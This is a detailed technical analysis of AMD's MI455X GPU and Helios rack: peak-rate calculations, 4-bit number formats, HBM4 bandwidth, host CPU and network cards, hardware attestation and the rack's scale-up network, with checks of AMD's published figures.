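Chips and Cheese gives the peak rate of one WGP as 65,536 operations on 4-bit numbers per clock cycle. Its four matrix units can each do 8,192 multiplications per cycle and add each product to a running sum. Engineers count that as two operations, so the WGP reaches 4 × 8,192 × 2 = 65,536. AMD's maximum clock speed is 2,400 megahertz, or 2.4 billion cycles per second. For the whole GPU:

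65,536 × 256 × 2.4 × 10^9 = 4.0265 × 10^16 operations per second

That is 40.265 petaflops, which AMD cuts to 40.26. The same calculation works for the other formats:

| Format | Operations per cycle in one WGP | MI455X | MI355X | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (MXFP4), matrix | 65,536 | 40.26 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops | 4× |
| 6-bit (MXFP6), matrix | 32,768 | 20.13 petaflops | 10 petaflops | 2× |
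| 8-bit (MXFP8), matrix | 32,768 | 20.13 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 4× |
| 16-bit, matrix | 8,192 | 5.03 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 2× |
| 32-bit, vector | 512 | 315 teraflops | 157.3 teraflops | 2× |

All but two of the MI355X figures come from Tom's Hardware. XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* gives the 10.1 petaflops at 4 bits, and the 5 petaflops at 8 bits follow from AMD's claim of a fourfold gain. Tom's Hardware lists 10 petaflops at 8 bits, which would make the gain only twofold, but that is probably the rate with *structured sparsity*, in which the GPU skips two of every four values because the model's developers have set them to zero. AMD's figure of 40.26 petaflops doesn't rely on structured sparsity.

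#### Why the gains differ

The MI455X has as many WGPs as the MI355X has compute units, so each WGP must do more per cycle. In the MI355X, the vector units, which handle calculations other than matrix multiplication, had 16 lanes and took four cycles to process an instruction for a group of 64 threads. The MI455X's vector units have 32 lanes and process an instruction for a group of 32 threads in one cycle. Doubling the lanes exactly doubles the throughput, so the gain didn't come from a higher clock speed.

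AMD doubled the matrix units' operations per cycle for the ordinary formats and quadrupled them for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. A multiplier for short numbers needs much less circuitry than one for long numbers, so adding capacity for the short formats takes the least silicon. AI companies also increasingly use these formats to run their models. The 6-bit rate only doubled because the MI355X already processed 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, while the MI455X processes them at the 8-bit rate.

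Between matrix multiplications, a model applies functions such as exponentials, which are used to turn scores into probabilities. AMD doubled the speed of the circuits for these functions and added an instruction for the hyperbolic tangent, which many neural networks use. If the 4-bit multiplications run four times faster and these functions only twice as fast, the functions take up a larger share of the total time than before.

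ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that AMD's own measurement of the MI455X, presented in August, was 20 petaflops at 4 bits, about half of the chip's peak. AMD put this at 3.3 times the MI355X's result, which implies about 6 petaflops for the older chip, or 60 percent of its peak. The MI455X was therefore much faster but used a smaller share of its theoretical capacity.

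### MXFP4: four bits and a shared scale

An MXFP4 number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. These four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Model parameters are often much smaller than 0.5, so most would round to zero if stored in these four bits alone.

The shared scale factor solves this. It has eight bits, is always a power of two and covers a block of 32 numbers. Software divides each number in the block by the scale factor and rounds the result to the nearest available value. To recover a number, the GPU multiplies the stored value by the scale factor.

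In this example, a block includes the numbers 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and 0.30 is its largest number. The usual scale is the power of two that gives a result between 4 and 8 when the largest number is divided by it, which here is 1/16. The right-hand half of the table uses 13/256, which isn't a power of two.

| Original | Divided by 1/16 | Stored | Recovered | Divided by 13/256 | Stored | Recovered |
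|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.250 | 5.91 | 6 | 0.305 |
| −0.10 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.094 | −1.97 | −2 | −0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With the power-of-two scale, the largest number ends up 17 percent too small, because the format has no value between 4 and 6. The finer scale cuts that error to less than 2 percent. The smallest number rounds to zero with both scales, because one large number sets the scale for the whole block.

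The MI455X can use these finer scales, which AMD calls *fractional*, and can also give every 16 numbers their own scale. With smaller blocks, one large number reduces the precision of fewer others. Both options are new. Shan and colleagues describe the MI355X as restricted to blocks of 32 with power-of-two scales.

Scaling adds little arithmetic because, when the GPU multiplies two blocks of 32 numbers in pairs, it can add up the products before applying the two scale factors to the sum. Storing an 8-bit scale factor for every 32 numbers raises memory use from 4 to 4.25 bits per number, so a trillion parameters take up 531 gigabytes rather than 500. With blocks of 16, each number takes 4.5 bits and the total is 563 gigabytes.

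One of the fractional formats, E5M3, uses five bits for the exponent and three for the fraction. A scale factor is never negative, so AMD uses the sign bit as an extra exponent bit. That lowers the smallest possible scale from 2^-9 to 2^-17, low enough for blocks of very small numbers. Shan and colleagues also found code in AMD's public software for running NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, directly on the MI455X. This could matter to customers because developers increasingly publish 4-bit versions of their models in Nvidia's format.

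Developers can also save memory without calculating in 4 bits. New *lookup-table* instructions replace each 4-bit code with a 4-, 6- or 8-bit number just before the multiplication. Each parameter takes up only 4 bits in HBM, but the arithmetic runs at the slower rate if the developer chooses a 6- or 8-bit format.

AMD says that fractional scales make training with 4-bit numbers practical. Training at this precision is harder than running a finished model because training makes many small corrections to the parameters, and rounding can erase them. The errors in the table suggest why finer scales would help, but AMD's white paper includes no training results to support the claim.

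### 432 gigabytes at 23.3 terabytes per second

The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4 memory in 12 stacks of 36 gigabytes, each made up of twelve 3-gigabyte chips. The MI355X has 288 gigabytes in eight stacks of the same capacity. The memory chips are no denser in the newer GPU, so the increase comes entirely from the four extra stacks.

Bandwidth depends on how many data connections there are and how fast each one works. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as the previous type. Twelve stacks have 24,576, and ServeTheHome gives the speed as about 7.6 gigatransfers per second, meaning that each connection carries 7.6 billion bits every second:

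12 × 2,048 × 7.6 × 10^9 ÷ 8 = 23.3 × 10^12 bytes per second

The MI355X has a third as many memory connections and runs them slightly faster, at about 8 gigatransfers per second, so the 2.9-fold increase in bandwidth comes entirely from the wider interface. At the new rate, the MI455X can read all 432 gigabytes of its memory about 54 times a second, up from 45 at the January rate.

The MI455X has 2.9 times the memory bandwidth of the MI355X and twice its 16-bit arithmetic throughput. ServeTheHome counts it among the rare chips whose bandwidth has grown faster than their arithmetic throughput, which is true for 16-bit numbers. For 4-bit numbers, which AMD uses for its headline figures, throughput grew fourfold, so each operation has about a quarter less bandwidth than on the MI355X.

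At the August conference, AMD reported a measured memory bandwidth of 20 terabytes per second, 86 percent of the peak, in a test of *decoding*, the stage at which a model generates its answer. The test used 8-bit numbers and a memory-saving form of attention, the part of a model that draws on earlier text. The GPU came much closer to its peak here than in the arithmetic test, which is promising because decoding depends mainly on memory. However, AMD ran the test itself, and it covered only one of the many operations in a complete model.

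#### Why the figure rose from 19.6

In January, AMD still gave the bandwidth as 19.6 terabytes per second, which implies about 6.4 gigatransfers per second on each of the same 24,576 connections. By June 2026, the date of the calculations behind AMD's white paper, the bandwidth figure had risen to 23.3 terabytes per second. The capacity stayed at 432 gigabytes, so the memory connections must have become 19 percent faster.

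When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, this change lets a model generate text up to 19 percent faster on the same GPU, so it is more than the "slight" upgrade Shan and colleagues describe. The bandwidth figure for the MI430X, a related chip, also rose, from 19.6 terabytes per second in TweakTown's *AMD reveals new Instinct MI430X AI GPU with HBM4* to 23.3 in GamesBeat's later *AMD unveils Instinct MI430X GPU for AI supercomputing*.

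AMD's white paper doesn't explain the increase. The most likely reason is that faster memory became easier to buy. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia raised its target to about 10.7 gigatransfers per second, and that memory makers had to rework their HBM4 to reach it. Stacks that miss Nvidia's target could still comfortably run at 7.6 gigatransfers per second. AMD may also have set a cautious speed before anyone had produced HBM4 in volume, then raised it after testing real parts. Either explanation fits a change that affected both chips equally.

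The rack's total memory capacity is still 31.1 terabytes, but AMD now lists its bandwidth as 1.67 petabytes per second, up from 1.4. Multiplying 23.3 terabytes per second by 72 GPUs gives 1.678 petabytes per second, so AMD seems to have dropped the last digit, as it did with 40.265 petaflops. In its white paper, AMD rounds the bandwidth to 1.7.

AMD no longer plans to put LPDDR5X, a slower and cheaper kind of memory, beside each MI455X. Earlier roadmaps included up to a terabyte per GPU, which would have added up to 72 terabytes to the rack, more than twice the capacity of the HBM4. Shan and colleagues think AMD dropped it because memory is in short supply. Data that doesn't fit in HBM now has to go to the CPU's memory or to storage.

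### Splitting one GPU into eight

Many AI models are far too small to need 432 gigabytes of memory. An operator can divide an MI455X into two, four or eight partitions at startup, and each partition appears to software as a separate GPU.

| Partitions | Compute dies in each | Memory in each | Peak 4-bit rate of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 432 GB | 40.3 petaflops |
| 2 | 4 | 216 GB | 20.1 petaflops |
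| 4 | 2 | 108 GB | 10.1 petaflops |
| 8 | 1 | 54 GB | 5.0 petaflops |

The smallest partition can hold a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 37 gigabytes in MXFP4 and leaves 17 for the conversations it is handling. A Helios rack divided this way would have 576 partitions. Each partition can serve a different virtual machine, so a cloud company can rent parts of one chip to several customers and keep their data separate.

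The chip's structure determines where the divisions fall. An undivided GPU spreads its data evenly over all 12 memory stacks, so about half of what a compute die reads comes from the far side of the package. At full speed, 5.8 terabytes per second would cross the middle in each direction. Chips and Cheese puts the link between the two fabric and cache dies at about 14 terabytes per second in total, or 7 each way, which is enough, with a modest margin, for the two halves to work as one chip.

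When the GPU is split into two or more partitions, AMD gives each half of the package its own six HBM4 stacks, so compute dies no longer have to fetch data from the other half. Partitions in the same half still share its stacks and L2 cache. AMD promises to isolate their data from each other, but a busy partition can presumably slow down the others in its half.

### The rest of the MI400 family

The MI455X is the largest GPU in AMD's MI400 series. In January, Tom's Hardware listed two others, the MI440X and the MI430X. AMD intended the MI440X for companies that want their own eight-GPU server. By the July launch, AMD was presenting the series as just the MI455X and the MI430X. In November, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, by the analyst Peddie (2026), described a line-up that also lacked the MI440X.

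The MI430X has the same memory as the MI455X but is meant for scientific computing. Simulations of weather or materials often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. The MI430X reaches 288 teraflops at 64 bits, compared with 5 for the MI455X, but its 4-bit rate is 9.2 petaflops, less than a quarter of the MI455X's. AMD tested 47 configurations of 11 scientific programs and concluded that most core physics and engineering codes need circuits built for 64-bit arithmetic, rather than software that emulates it. Four European and American supercomputers will use the chip, including Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* gives early 2027 as AMD's target for the first shipments.

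On 12 November 2026, AMD added the MI450X, a second GPU for Helios. The name is confusing because AMD had earlier called the MI455X the "MI450 Series". The MI450X has the same arithmetic rates and network links as the MI455X but only 288 gigabytes of memory, which gives a full rack 20.7 terabytes. Peddie expects the MI450X to cost less, although AMD hasn't published a price.

Peddie reports that the cheaper model has eight stacks of memory but the same 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth as the MI455X. Eight stacks have 16,384 data connections, so each would have to run at 11.4 gigatransfers per second, which is 50% faster than in the MI455X and also faster than Nvidia's memory. This is possible, since ServeTheHome gives HBM4's current maximum as 13 gigatransfers per second, but such fast memory would be a strange choice for the cheaper model.

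Twelve stacks of eight memory chips each, instead of 12 chips each, would be a simpler explanation for the same figures. Each stack would hold 24 gigabytes, for a total of 288, and the bandwidth would stay the same because the number and speed of the connections wouldn't change. The "eight" may therefore refer to the height of the stacks rather than their number. ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026) gives the same capacity and also reports unchanged bandwidth, but doesn't mention a number of stacks.

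Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's orders are for a custom version of the GPU with four compute dies and six shorter memory stacks of eight chips each. It has half the standard GPU's computing power and, with 3-gigabyte chips, a third of its memory, or 144 gigabytes. Meta's engineers chose it for recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements that users see and need more CPU power per GPU. Shan and colleagues consider it a poor choice for large language models, because a rack of these GPUs would have far less memory and computing power to share.

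## The host processor and the network cards in each compute tray

Each compute tray has four MI455X GPUs, one CPU that prepares their work, and up to 12 network chips that exchange data with other racks. According to AMD's white paper on the GPU, the CPU sits at the front of the tray with 16 memory modules and slots for five solid-state drives. Two liquid-cooled circuit boards near the front corners each carry four or six Pensando Vulcano chips, which are called network interface cards (NICs) even though they are not separate cards. Next to one of the boards is a Pensando Salina *data processing unit* (DPU), a network card that also handles security and storage. A small management module has its own Ethernet port, so operators can configure the tray without using the networks that carry customers' data.

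| Link | Type | Peak rate in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to the switch trays | UALink over Ethernet | 1,800 GB/s per GPU |
| GPU to CPU | Infinity Fabric, 16 lanes | 128 GB/s per GPU |
| GPU to Vulcano | UALink, 8 lanes | 128 GB/s per NIC |
| Vulcano to other racks | 800-gigabit Ethernet | 100 GB/s per NIC |
| CPU to Salina | PCIe Gen 5, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s |
| Salina to the rest of the data centre | 400-gigabit Ethernet | 50 GB/s |

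PCIe is the usual connection between a CPU and the cards in a computer, and each PCIe link consists of parallel connections called lanes. The Vulcano network cards connect to the GPUs, so traffic between racks bypasses the CPU.

### What the CPU does while the GPUs calculate

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the CPU converts the text into the numeric codes the model takes as input. It groups the question with other users' requests and controls which programs the GPUs run on which data. The GPUs produce codes for the answer, and the CPU converts them into text. During training, the CPU reads files, unpacks them and assembles the next batch of examples while the GPUs work on the current one. It also saves copies of the model to storage.

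A slow CPU can waste a lot of GPU time. In each millisecond that the four GPUs wait for the CPU to schedule their next step, they could have done 160 trillion 4-bit operations at their peak rate. Many scheduling steps depend on the one before, so they must run in order and extra cores don't help. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) explains that single-core speed and fast connections therefore matter more than core count in a CPU that serves GPUs.

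An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. These tools mostly run on CPUs. Thousands of agents can run tools at the same time, and their code often stalls waiting for data. Each core of the Helios CPU can handle two streams of instructions, called threads, so one can use the core while the other is stalled. AMD puts the gain at 30 to 50 percent for this kind of code, according to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*.

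A Helios tray can run some of these tools itself, but AMD intends heavy tool use to run on separate servers full of many-core CPUs. A company whose agents spend much of their time running code will probably need both.

### Ninety-six fast cores instead of 256

The CPU belongs to AMD's EPYC 9006 series, code-named Venice. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a Zen 6 design, AMD's newest core type, made with TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The series goes up to 256 cores and 512 threads, which AMD reaches by using a compact version of the core. According to AMD's specifications, models with the larger standard core have at most 96 cores but run at up to 5 gigahertz, compared with 4.1 gigahertz for the 256-core EPYC 9996.

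AMD's white paper specifies the 96-core EPYC 9G76 for each of the 18 compute trays, which gives a Helios rack 1,728 CPU cores. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), a report from the July launch, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers AMD's August presentation, also give 96 cores. In January, ServeTheHome reported 4,608 cores per rack, a figure that assumes the largest model, with 256 cores, in every tray.

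The standard rack has 1,728 CPU cores. A customer can build one with 4,608, because AMD has confirmed that any Venice model for the same socket fits the tray, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. The larger CPU would suit a company that wants to run many tools beside its GPUs, but it would be slower at scheduling. Each one draws up to 600 watts, so 18 of them could draw nearly 11 kilowatts.

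#### Memory for the CPU

Each tray has sixteen 64-gigabyte modules of DDR5, the ordinary type of server memory, for a total of about 1 terabyte per tray and 18 terabytes per rack. Using 128-gigabyte modules would double the rack's total to 36 terabytes. StorageReview gives a maximum of 4 terabytes per tray, or 72 terabytes per rack.

The standard terabyte of host memory is less than the 1.73 terabytes of HBM4 on the tray's four GPUs, so it has limited room for data that overflows from HBM. Split evenly, it provides at most 256 gigabytes per GPU, and the operating system and other programs need some of that.

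AMD advertises memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second for Venice. The CPU has 16 memory channels, each of which moves eight bytes at a time:

16 × 8 × 12.8 × 10^9 = 1.638 × 10^12 bytes per second

Reaching 12.8 billion transfers per second requires MRDIMMs, memory modules that read two sets of chips at once. Ordinary modules, called RDIMMs, run at 8 billion, which gives a total memory bandwidth of 1.02 terabytes per second.

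It isn't certain whether Helios uses RDIMMs or MRDIMMs. ServeTheHome lists MRDIMMs, while AMD's white paper lists RDIMMs and StorageReview treats MRDIMMs as an upgrade. RDIMMs seem more likely, although the white paper gives their bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes per second, which is the figure for MRDIMMs. The choice hardly matters for the GPUs, because their four links to the CPU can carry only 512 gigabytes per second in total, half of what the slower RDIMMs supply.

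### A coherent link between CPU and GPU

The MI355X connects to its CPU by PCIe Gen 5, which carries 64 gigabytes per second each way over 16 lanes. In Helios, AMD replaces this with Infinity Fabric, its own technology for connecting processors. The new link also has 16 lanes, but each carries 64 gigabits per second instead of 32:

16 × 64 ÷ 8 = 128 gigabytes per second each way

AMD adds the two directions together and advertises 256.

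The link runs at the same speed as PCIe Gen 6, which is probably not a coincidence. George Cozma of Chips and Cheese suggested to StorageReview that the link runs over the CPU's PCIe circuits, which would explain why any Venice model works in a Helios tray. ServeTheHome likewise describes the link as effectively a dedicated PCIe Gen 6 connection with cache coherency.

With a coherent link, the hardware tracks cached copies of data and prevents the CPU from using outdated ones. Suppose the CPU caches a list of waiting requests from a GPU's memory, and the GPU then changes an entry. Without coherency, the CPU could keep using its old copy unless the programmer had told it to fetch a new one. Coherency lets the two processors work on a single list, with less copying and fewer opportunities for mistakes.

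AMD expects this to help with the *KV cache*, the intermediate results that a language model stores for text it has already processed. The cache grows with the length of a conversation, and a busy server can run out of HBM to hold it. Moving 50 gigabytes of the cache from the CPU's memory to a GPU takes about 0.4 seconds over the new link, compared with 0.8 over PCIe Gen 5. The GPU can read the same amount from its own memory in 0.002 seconds. CPU memory is therefore a reasonable place to keep the cache of a user who has paused, but it is too slow for data that the GPU needs at every step.

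AMD also claims that GPUs produce 1.8 times as much text per second with a Venice host as with its predecessor, Turin. StorageReview traced this claim to a test in which a GPU ran Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, by fetching its parameters from the CPU's memory. The old PCIe link ran at 89 to 95 percent of its maximum speed, so doubling that maximum should nearly double the output. But Helios would have little reason to run the model this way, because at 16 bits per parameter it takes up about 60 gigabytes, and a single MI455X could hold seven copies in its own memory.

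The link between the CPU and the GPUs is still one of the weaker parts of the tray. StorageReview lists Nvidia's equivalent at 1.8 terabytes per second from one CPU to two GPUs. Even if the two GPUs share that bandwidth, each gets 900 gigabytes per second, 3.5 times the Helios figure. AMD plans a host CPU with faster links, Verano, for the second half of 2027.

The solid-state drives connect to the CPU, so anything a GPU reads from them has to cross the Infinity Fabric link and adds to its load. Nvidia's newest NIC contains a PCIe switch that drives can connect to directly, so Nvidia's GPUs can read from them without involving the CPU.

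### UALink or PCIe for the network cards?

Helios uses the special boards, on which each Vulcano connects to a GPU by UALink. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, the product page for Helios, mentions UALink, but an AMD brochure dated July 2026 describes the Vulcano as connecting to the host by PCIe, which is wrong for the standard Helios tray. The chip has both interfaces. According to AMD's product brief for the Vulcano, PCIe is the host interface on the standard adapter cards, which go into ordinary servers.

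Connecting the NICs to the GPUs over UALink instead of PCIe lets AMD give each GPU three NICs instead of two. Each NIC has an 800-gigabit port, so its link to the GPU must carry at least 800 gigabits per second. PCIe Gen 6 carries 64 gigabits per second per lane, so eight lanes are too few and each NIC takes 16. UALink carries 128 per lane, so eight lanes are enough. The MI455X can provide either two 16-lane PCIe links or three 8-lane UALink links. UALink is only a short private connection between the GPU and the Vulcano NIC here, and the Ethernet network begins at the NIC's outer port.

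#### Where 43 terabytes per second comes from

Helios supports up to three NICs per GPU, and AMD bases its headline figures on that maximum. AMD sells four-chip and six-chip boards for Helios, and each tray holds two boards. ServeTheHome was told that customers can choose between two and three NICs per GPU, and it photographed a board at the launch with four of its six positions filled. StorageReview treats three as the standard configuration.

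One Vulcano sends 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second and can receive the same amount at the same time.

| | Two NICs per GPU | Three NICs per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| NICs per tray | 8 | 12 |
| NICs per rack | 144 | 216 |
| Rate in each direction | 14.4 TB/s | 21.6 TB/s |
| Both directions added | 28.8 TB/s | 43.2 TB/s |

AMD's figure of 43 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth is thus correct for a fully equipped rack. A customer who chooses the smaller boards gets a third less and loses the 50 percent advantage that AMD claims over Nvidia.

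Some customers may not use the Vulcano. ServeTheHome also saw a tray with slots for cards in the standard OCP NIC 3.0 format, which would let a customer install NICs from other vendors, such as Broadcom.

At the launch, AMD gave a measured scale-out rate of 190 gigabytes per second. StorageReview reports the figure but not the number of NICs. If it is the one-way rate for a GPU with two NICs, it is 95 percent of the peak, which is an excellent result, but with three NICs it would be only 63 percent.

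### A message to another rack

Suppose a GPU has to send 300 megabytes of training results to a GPU in another rack. Its three NICs can take 100 megabytes each, which at full speed takes one millisecond. Each share travels like this:

1. Software gives the Vulcano the data's address in GPU memory, its length and its destination. The Vulcano reads the data directly from the GPU. This is *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), in which the network cards move data between the memories of two machines without either CPU copying it.
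2. The Vulcano cuts the data into packets, about 25,000 of them at 4 kilobytes each, and spreads them over many routes through the network.
3. Ethernet switches forward the packets. Some routes are faster than others, so packets arrive in the wrong order.
4. The receiving Vulcano writes each packet straight to its proper place in the other GPU's memory, without holding it until the earlier ones arrive.
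5. Once the whole message is there, the Vulcano reports that it is complete. It reports messages in the order the sender sent them, so the software never notices the disorder.

*Packet spray*, which spreads the packets of one connection over several routes, fixes a weakness of ordinary Ethernet in AI clusters. Switches normally send all of a connection's packets along the same route to keep them in order. This works well for thousands of small connections, which spread out evenly by chance. But GPUs open a few very large connections, and two of them can end up on the same cable, each getting half its speed, while other cables carry nothing. In training, every GPU may then have to wait for the slower transfer.

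#### Lost packets and crowded routes

A switch that receives packets faster than it can forward them eventually drops some. Such losses are a problem for RoCEv2, the older standard for RDMA over Ethernet, because many cards that use it resend the missing packet and everything after it. Operators therefore often configure switches to pause senders before any packets are lost, but a pause can spread through the network and delay unrelated traffic.

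The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that includes AMD, wrote a standard to handle these problems better. The receiver can identify which packets are missing, and the sender resends only those. If notice of a lost packet takes 10 microseconds to arrive, a Vulcano at full speed has already sent another megabyte, or about 250 packets. The sender then resends only the lost packet, whereas the old method would also resend the 250 that followed it.

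To avoid losses in the first place, the Vulcano monitors congestion on each route and moves traffic away from crowded ones. Operators can choose where the routing decisions take place, as AMD's *Scaling Out Future-Ready AI Infrastructure* explains:

- The NIC can vary a value in each packet's header, which the switches use to pick a route. The switches need no special setup, so this suits large networks with many equally good routes.
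- With *source routing*, the NIC sets each packet's exact route. If a cable fails, it can redirect the traffic without waiting for a switch to react.
- Switches that can balance traffic packet by packet can choose the routes themselves, and the NIC only deals with the resulting disorder.

The Vulcano can follow several sets of rules because its 192 small processors run programs in P4, a language for handling network packets. AMD or a customer can change the rules with new software. One alternative to Ultra Ethernet is Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which OpenAI developed with AMD and other companies. In August, AMD presented a comparison in which MRC was faster than RoCEv2 at *all-reduce*, an operation that adds up results from many GPUs and gives every GPU the total. MRC needed only one connection, while RoCEv2 needed a growing number. An earlier AMD guide, also titled *Scaling Out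 Future-Ready AI Infrastructure*, gives an average gain of 25 percent over RoCEv2 from Ultra Ethernet's methods on the Vulcano's predecessor, the Pollara 400.

Operators can also protect against switch failures by building several separate networks, known as planes. On the Helios boards, each Vulcano can divide its port into four 200-gigabit connections, one for each plane. If one plane fails, the card loses a quarter of its bandwidth and the other three planes keep working.

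#### Two claims that don't belong together

AMD says the Vulcano makes AI jobs finish up to 13 percent faster and cuts network switching costs by up to 33 percent.

The 13 percent figure comes from a simulation of 8,000 MI455X GPUs training a large model, with three NICs per GPU instead of two. AMD (2026) attributes the gain to fewer retransmissions and stalls, but the footnote mentions only the different number of NICs. Three NICs cut transfer times by a third, so a 13 percent shorter run implies that with two NICs, the GPUs would spend nearly 40 percent of their time on transfers. Good training software hides much of this delay by transferring data while the GPUs calculate, and AMD left one such technique out of the simulation. Customers who use it will probably gain less from the third NIC.

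AMD's cost claim contains arithmetic errors. Its product brief compares networks for 32,000 GPUs and puts the total at $124 million with a competitor's NICs and $93 million with AMD's. The $31 million difference is a saving of 25 percent. It is 33 percent only when divided by AMD's lower price, which is the wrong base for a saving. The individual items also don't add up to the totals, and AMD enters $60 million for 1,500 switches that would cost $119 million at the listed price of $79,587 each. Recalculating from the listed quantities and prices gives a saving of about 27 percent, so a quarter is a fair summary of AMD's own estimate.

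AMD's cheaper network also has only one 1.6-terabit transceiver per GPU, which is enough for two Vulcano cards but not three, so a customer who wants the faster training has to buy a bigger network than the one in the cost comparison.

### Salina and the outside world

Users' questions, training files and stored models reach the rack through a separate network, usually called the front end. Each tray connects to it through one Salina at 400 gigabits per second. The 18 Salinas in a rack carry 0.9 terabytes per second in each direction, compared with 21.6 terabytes per second for a full set of Vulcanos. Questions and answers need little bandwidth because they are mostly text, but loading models takes more. Filling the memory of a tray's four GPUs through its Salina takes at least 35 seconds, which is acceptable for a model that will run for days.

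The Salina does work that the CPU would otherwise do. AMD's product brief lists firewalls, encryption and virtual networks, which keep different customers' traffic apart on the same cables. The Salina can also make a drive elsewhere in the building look like one inside the tray. The CPU sends an ordinary read command, and the Salina encrypts it and passes it to the right storage server.

It can also move parts of the KV cache to the CPU's memory, a local drive or remote storage when HBM is full, then bring them back when the user returns. Retrieving 20 gigabytes from remote storage would take at least 0.4 seconds. For a long conversation, that may well be quicker than reprocessing all the text on the GPUs.

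AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) claims that the Salina frees as many as 22 CPU cores per server for AI work. That would be almost a quarter of the cores in a Helios tray. The footnote refers to a Microsoft service that moved its load balancing (distributing incoming requests among servers) from ordinary servers to AMD DPUs. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) also identifies Microsoft as the source of the number. A Helios tray that does less load balancing would save fewer cores.

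The same post puts the Salina at 1.4 times the performance of Nvidia's BlueField-3, measured in packets per second. The more relevant competitor is now the BlueField-4 in Nvidia's newest racks, which StorageReview lists at 800 gigabits per second, twice the Salina's speed.

### Checking what the hardware is running

A company that rents part of a Helios rack may want to load a secret model or private medical records onto a machine someone else controls. Encryption protects the data in transit, but the company also needs to know that the chips are genuine and that nobody has replaced their *firmware*, the built-in software that starts them.

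The MI455X has a hardware *root of trust* for this purpose, a small part of the chip whose starting code nobody can change after manufacture. AMD uses a method called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine. In general, it works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, the fixed code calculates a fingerprint of the first piece of firmware, a short number that changes if even one bit of the firmware does.
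2. It combines the fingerprint with a secret unique to that chip to produce a cryptographic key. Altered firmware leads to a different key.
3. Each piece of firmware takes the fingerprint of the next one before starting it.
4. The customer's software sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns its fingerprints with a digital signature that covers that number. An attacker can't reuse an old answer, because the random number would be wrong.
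5. The customer's software compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the model.

Steps 4 and 5 are called *attestation*. The GPU exchanges these messages in a standard format, the Security Protocol and Data Model, so customers can use the same checking software for devices from different makers. AMD also offers attestation while the machine is running. The Venice CPU adds a verifiable record of its manufacture, which should make counterfeit or tampered parts easier to detect.

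Attestation shows which firmware is running, but approved firmware can still have security flaws. AMD therefore encrypts the CPU's external memory and the links between chips, and changes the link keys frequently. These measures cover the CPU, the GPUs and the NICs, because data would be exposed at any one left unprotected.

The current GPU, the MI455X, has one known gap. AMD warned in a footnote to its August presentation, reported by ServeTheHome, that a malicious *hypervisor* (the software that divides a computer among several customers) can undermine some of the GPU's integrity guarantees. Data and models would remain confidential, so a customer who distrusts the cloud company could still keep a model secret on Helios, but couldn't be sure that the results were safe from tampering.

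## How 72 GPUs are joined into one system

The scale-up network gives all 72 GPUs a common set of memory addresses, so each GPU can use the memory of the other 71. A processor reads memory with a *load* instruction, which copies a value from a numbered address, and writes to it with a *store*. In Helios, an address can refer to the HBM of any GPU in the rack, while in most computers it refers to memory in the same box. Engineers call a group of processors with common addresses a shared load and store domain.

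GPUs in different racks can't do this. According to AMD's white paper, they use RDMA and message passing, so software has to arrange each transfer and check that it has finished. This method works well for large blocks of data but is clumsy for a few bytes.

Loading data from another GPU is useful only if the data arrives quickly, because part of the requesting GPU may sit idle until it does. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026) gives round-trip times of under 5 microseconds for scale-up networks, which join fewer than 2,000 processors, and under 15 microseconds for scale-out networks, which join up to 512,000. Vaidya is an engineer at Broadcom, which makes the switch chips in Helios.

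Although the rack's memory shares one set of addresses, a GPU can read its own HBM about 13 times faster than HBM elsewhere in the rack, so programmers still try to keep data near the GPU that uses it most. They also can't assume that the hardware keeps cached copies up to date across the rack. In its white paper, AMD promises this for the link between CPU and GPU but not for the scale-up network. ServeTheHome, however, describes UALink in general as cache-coherent.

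### Following one read across the rack

Suppose a GPU near the top of the rack needs 36 megabytes of data from a GPU near the bottom. Each GPU has 36 links to the switches, and the read goes roughly like this:

1. Software gives the data's address, its destination and its length to a *direct memory access* (DMA) engine, a circuit that copies memory while the WGPs get on with their calculations.
2. The engine's front-end unit splits the request into pieces and distributes them among back-end units, which are in the link interfaces. With an even split, each link handles one megabyte.
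3. Each back-end unit produces read requests with addresses in the other GPU's memory. The interface wraps them in Ethernet frames, whose headers identify the destination.
4. A switch reads the header of each frame and forwards it over one of its links to the second GPU.
5. The second GPU unwraps the requests, reads its HBM and sends the data back in frames of its own, again through one switch.
6. The first GPU writes the data to its memory. The transfer is complete when the last piece arrives.

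The 36 links work at the same time, and at peak speed each moves its megabyte in 20 microseconds. AMD's white paper describes the splitting and the single pass through a switch but not the frame format. Steps 3 to 5 follow the usual pattern for such a network. AMD could also have the second GPU push the data without a separate request for each piece, since Vaidya notes that chip designers differ on whether to push or pull data.

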